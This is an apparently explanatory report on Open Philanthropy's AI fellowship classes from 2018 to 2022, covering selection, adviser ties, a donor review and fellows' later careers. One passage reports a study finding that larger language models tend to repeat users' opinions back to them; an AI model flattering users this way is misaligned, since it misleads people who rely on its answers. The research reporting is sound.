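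The 2019 class's work was closer to safety. Smitha Milli wanted to make systems "more value-aligned", for instance by learning what users prefer even when they behave irrationally. Ilyas, Julius Adebayo and Lydia Liu all worked on reliability, and Pratyusha Kalluri worked on interpretability. Aidan Gomez, by contrast, was looking for ways to scale neural networks towards trillions of parameters. His biography also mentions an ethical interest in the risks, but research of this kind makes AI more capable whatever its author's views.

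By the same rough standard for all three years, three of seven fellows in 2018, six of eight in 2019 and five of ten in 2020 either named safety or alignment in their biographies or worked on something close to Open Philanthropy's example topics. So the 2020 class did not continue a trend towards safety. If anything, it was broader than the 2019 class, although the borderline cases could change how the classes rank.

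Open Philanthropy's description of the programme barely changed between 2018 and 2020. All three announcements use the same words for the criteria, the broad mandate and the planned gatherings. The selection work may still have changed, because Olsson joined Dewey as an investigator in the year that applications doubled.

### Ties between the classes

Four of the ten fellows in 2020 were connected to an earlier class through their supervisors. Maddison, a 2018 fellow, was by then co-supervising Dami Choi at Toronto. Yarin Gal advised both Clare Lyle and Gomez, and Dan Jurafsky advised both Peter Henderson and Kalluri. Moritz Hardt, who co-advised Frances Ding, also advised Milli and Lydia Liu from the 2019 class.

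These connections could have several causes. A professor whose student has won an award is more likely to tell the next student about it, and investigators may give more weight to a referee they already know. Good students also cluster around a few well-known advisers, which alone would produce some overlap. Without a list of unsuccessful applicants, it is impossible to tell whether students with such connections had a better chance.

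The fellowship did not create all of the ties. *Dami Choi CV* lists a 2019 paper on optimisers that Choi wrote with Maddison and others, months before she won the award. She later worked with Johannes Treutlein, a 2022 fellow, on a paper about whether language models can piece together facts scattered through their training data. They may have met through the Open Philanthropy fellowship or through the Astra Fellowship, where Choi spent the first half of 2024.

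Ding's case is similar. In her Berkeley thesis, *Re-examining Metrics for Success in Machine Learning*, Ding (2024) thanks a long list of friends and labmates, including four fellows from other years (Milli, Lydia Liu, Meena Jagadeesan and Cassidy Laidlaw). All four also studied at Berkeley, so she could easily have met them without Open Philanthropy's help. She doesn't mention the fellowship in her acknowledgements.

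### A donor's check on the 2018 class

A December 2020 edition of an annual review of AI safety organisations, written for donors, covered the 2018 class's publications. Based on a scan of the abstracts on the fellows' websites, it found that more than half of the fellows had published nothing relevant to AI safety in 2019 or 2020. Only one had co-authored a paper that the reviewer considered highly relevant. The review also estimated that Open Philanthropy spent about $19 million on AI that year, of which the 2020 class would make up around 12%.

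The reviewer understood that Open Philanthropy had deliberately kept the fellowships broader than AI safety, but added, "I do not really understand what they are intended for". According to the reviewer, Open Philanthropy answered that they were partly meant to build a community.

That answer was consistent with what Open Philanthropy had written since 2018. A community of fellows could be valuable if it led machine learning researchers to take the risks more seriously or helped them find collaborators, but this is hard to test because Open Philanthropy has published no account of the gatherings or what came out of them.

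The finding is believable, since more than half of seven means at least four people, and four of the seven biographies from 2018 describe general machine learning research. Most of these students apparently continued the work they were doing when they won.

The review has several weaknesses as a judgement on the programme. An abstract may not show why an author chose a problem, and students don't always keep their websites up to date. The reviewer also decided what counted as relevant, and had narrower views than many researchers. For example, the reviewer regarded concerns about algorithmic bias as essentially political, so Raghunathan's work on fairness would probably have earned little credit.

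The check also came only two and a half years after the award. A paper from early 2019 may have grown out of a project that began before the fellowship. By looking only at papers, the reviewer could miss changes in what the fellows believed or planned to do next. The reviewer concentrated on papers because they are much easier to measure than outreach, and because the reviewer believed that progress had to come from persuading AI researchers, partly by publishing good work. Persuasion was also close to Karnofsky's aim in 2016, but papers are an indirect measure of it.

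### What the 2020 fellows did next

Dan Hendrycks, the only 2020 fellow whose biography mentioned safe AI, co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. He was its director in May 2023, when it published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and hundreds of researchers signed it.

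Ethan Perez joined Anthropic. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), he and his colleagues used language models to write tests for other language models, which is far quicker than having people write them. They found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them. In 2020 Perez wanted systems that could answer questions people cannot, and a model that repeats people's opinions would be a poor source of such answers.

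Alex Tamkin also went to Anthropic. According to FAR.AI's profile *Alex Tamkin*, he works on understanding and controlling large language models. One of his projects changed a network so that each layer passes on a list of on-or-off codes instead of a dense set of numbers, which makes the network easier to inspect and steer with little loss of performance. His dblp bibliography, *Alex Tamkin*, includes a 2025 study of which work tasks people use Anthropic's model Claude for.

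Choi has worked since August 2024 at Transluce, which the MATS page *Jacob Steinhardt* describes as a non-profit lab building technology for understanding frontier AI systems. Steinhardt, who advised Hendrycks and Ding, founded the lab and is its chief executive.

Two of the fellows became professors. Leqi Liu is an assistant professor at the University of Texas at Austin and spends a fifth of her time at Google. She describes her overall goal as "controllable machine intelligence that serves humanity safely". Peter Henderson is an assistant professor of computer science and public affairs at Princeton, and his interests include AI law and policy (Princeton Engineering's *Peter Henderson*). He also earned a law degree from Stanford. RegLab's *Peter Henderson* lists safe AI systems among his research aims.

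Lyle went to DeepMind after an Oxford doctorate that OATML's *Clare Lyle* dates from 2018 to 2023. At DeepMind she has studied why neural networks can lose the ability to adapt to new information after long training. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is also about this problem. This work continues her earlier interest in the theory of learning.

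The remaining three work further from alignment. Cody Coleman co-founded Coactive, whose software lets businesses search their images and video, according to MIT's *Helping machines understand visual content with AI* (2025). HumanX's *Cody Coleman* still lists him as Coactive's chief executive. Stanislav Fort co-founded AISLE, which uses AI to find and fix security flaws in software. Ding is a machine learning scientist at the biotechnology company Genentech, according to *Frances Ding* on The Org, a third-party directory.

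On a generous count, six of the ten fellows went on to work at least partly on safety or something close to it: Hendrycks, Perez, Tamkin, Choi, Henderson and Liu. A stricter count might exclude the two professors, whose interests are wider, leaving four. Only one fellow named safety in 2020. Neither count can be fairly compared with the reviewer's result for 2018, because the reviewer counted papers over two years, whereas these counts are based on jobs and stated aims over six, and people tend to describe their own work flatteringly.

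The date of a check can matter a great deal, since an early one would have counted Ding and probably missed Choi. Choi's papers from her first two years as a doctoral student were mostly about optimisation. In 2023 she published one on tools for verifying claims about which data a developer used to train a model, and then moved into safety work full-time. One of Ding's early projects examined the measures that researchers use to compare the internal representations of neural networks. She found that popular measures often disagreed about basic questions, which is a useful result for interpretability. In the third and fourth years of her PhD she turned to biology, and the last part of her thesis is about bias in models of proteins.

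### Why careers cannot show the fellowship's effect

Measuring the fellowship's effect would require knowing what the same ten people would have done without it. Open Philanthropy picked them from hundreds of applicants partly because they were excellent and interested in AI's long-term effects. They were likely to find good jobs, some of them in safety, whoever paid for their PhDs.

The value of the grant depends heavily on how many fellows would have ended up in similar work without it, which can't be inferred from their careers alone. On the generous count of six, if five would have done similar work anyway, Open Philanthropy spent $2.3 million to gain one person. If only two would have, it gained four, at $575,000 each.

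Some evidence points to a small effect. Hendrycks was already working on safety when he won, and he, Perez and Lyle had other funding. Choi held a Canadian government scholarship from 2020 to 2023, so at least four members of the class had other awards. The job market also changed. Anthropic, which was founded after Open Philanthropy announced the class, later hired two of the ten. As the field grew, many machine learning researchers with no connection to Open Philanthropy moved into safety.

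The fellowship could still have had effects that don't show up in a list of jobs. A conversation at a gathering, for instance, might change what somebody works on years later. The freedom to choose a topic could also lead fellows away from safety. Ding credits her advisers with encouraging her to explore, and a fellowship with no required topic would have made it easier for her to switch to biology.

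A better test would compare the fellows with the applicants who narrowly missed out. They would have had similar records and interests, so a clear difference between the groups would be reasonable evidence of an effect. Ten fellows are too few to detect anything but a large effect, so pooling all the classes would help. Open Philanthropy has the names of the unsuccessful applicants but has not published such a comparison.

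### The classes of 2021 and 2022

The figures for 2021 conflict. Open Philanthropy announced four fellows at a cost of $1 million, but its page has five biographies. Good Ventures lists five fellows and $1.3 million, which matches the biographies and is probably right. Five fellows from 397 applicants is an acceptance rate of about 1.3%, half the 2020 rate.

In 2022, Open Philanthropy named eleven fellows at an estimated total cost of $1.84 million and did not give the number of applicants. If that total includes only its half of the funding for the five fellows it shared with the Future of Life Institute, it paid for the equivalent of 8.5 full fellowships, at about $216,000 each. This class focused much more on safety than the 2020 class, since at least seven of the eleven biographies describe work on alignment or on keeping advanced AI safe. Open Philanthropy still wrote about fostering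 a community but no longer mentioned regular gatherings.

The grants database lists no class after 2022, and Open Philanthropy gives no reason there for stopping. The 2022 class included students who were about to start their PhDs, so if the fifth-year rule still applied, some of them could receive support until 2027.
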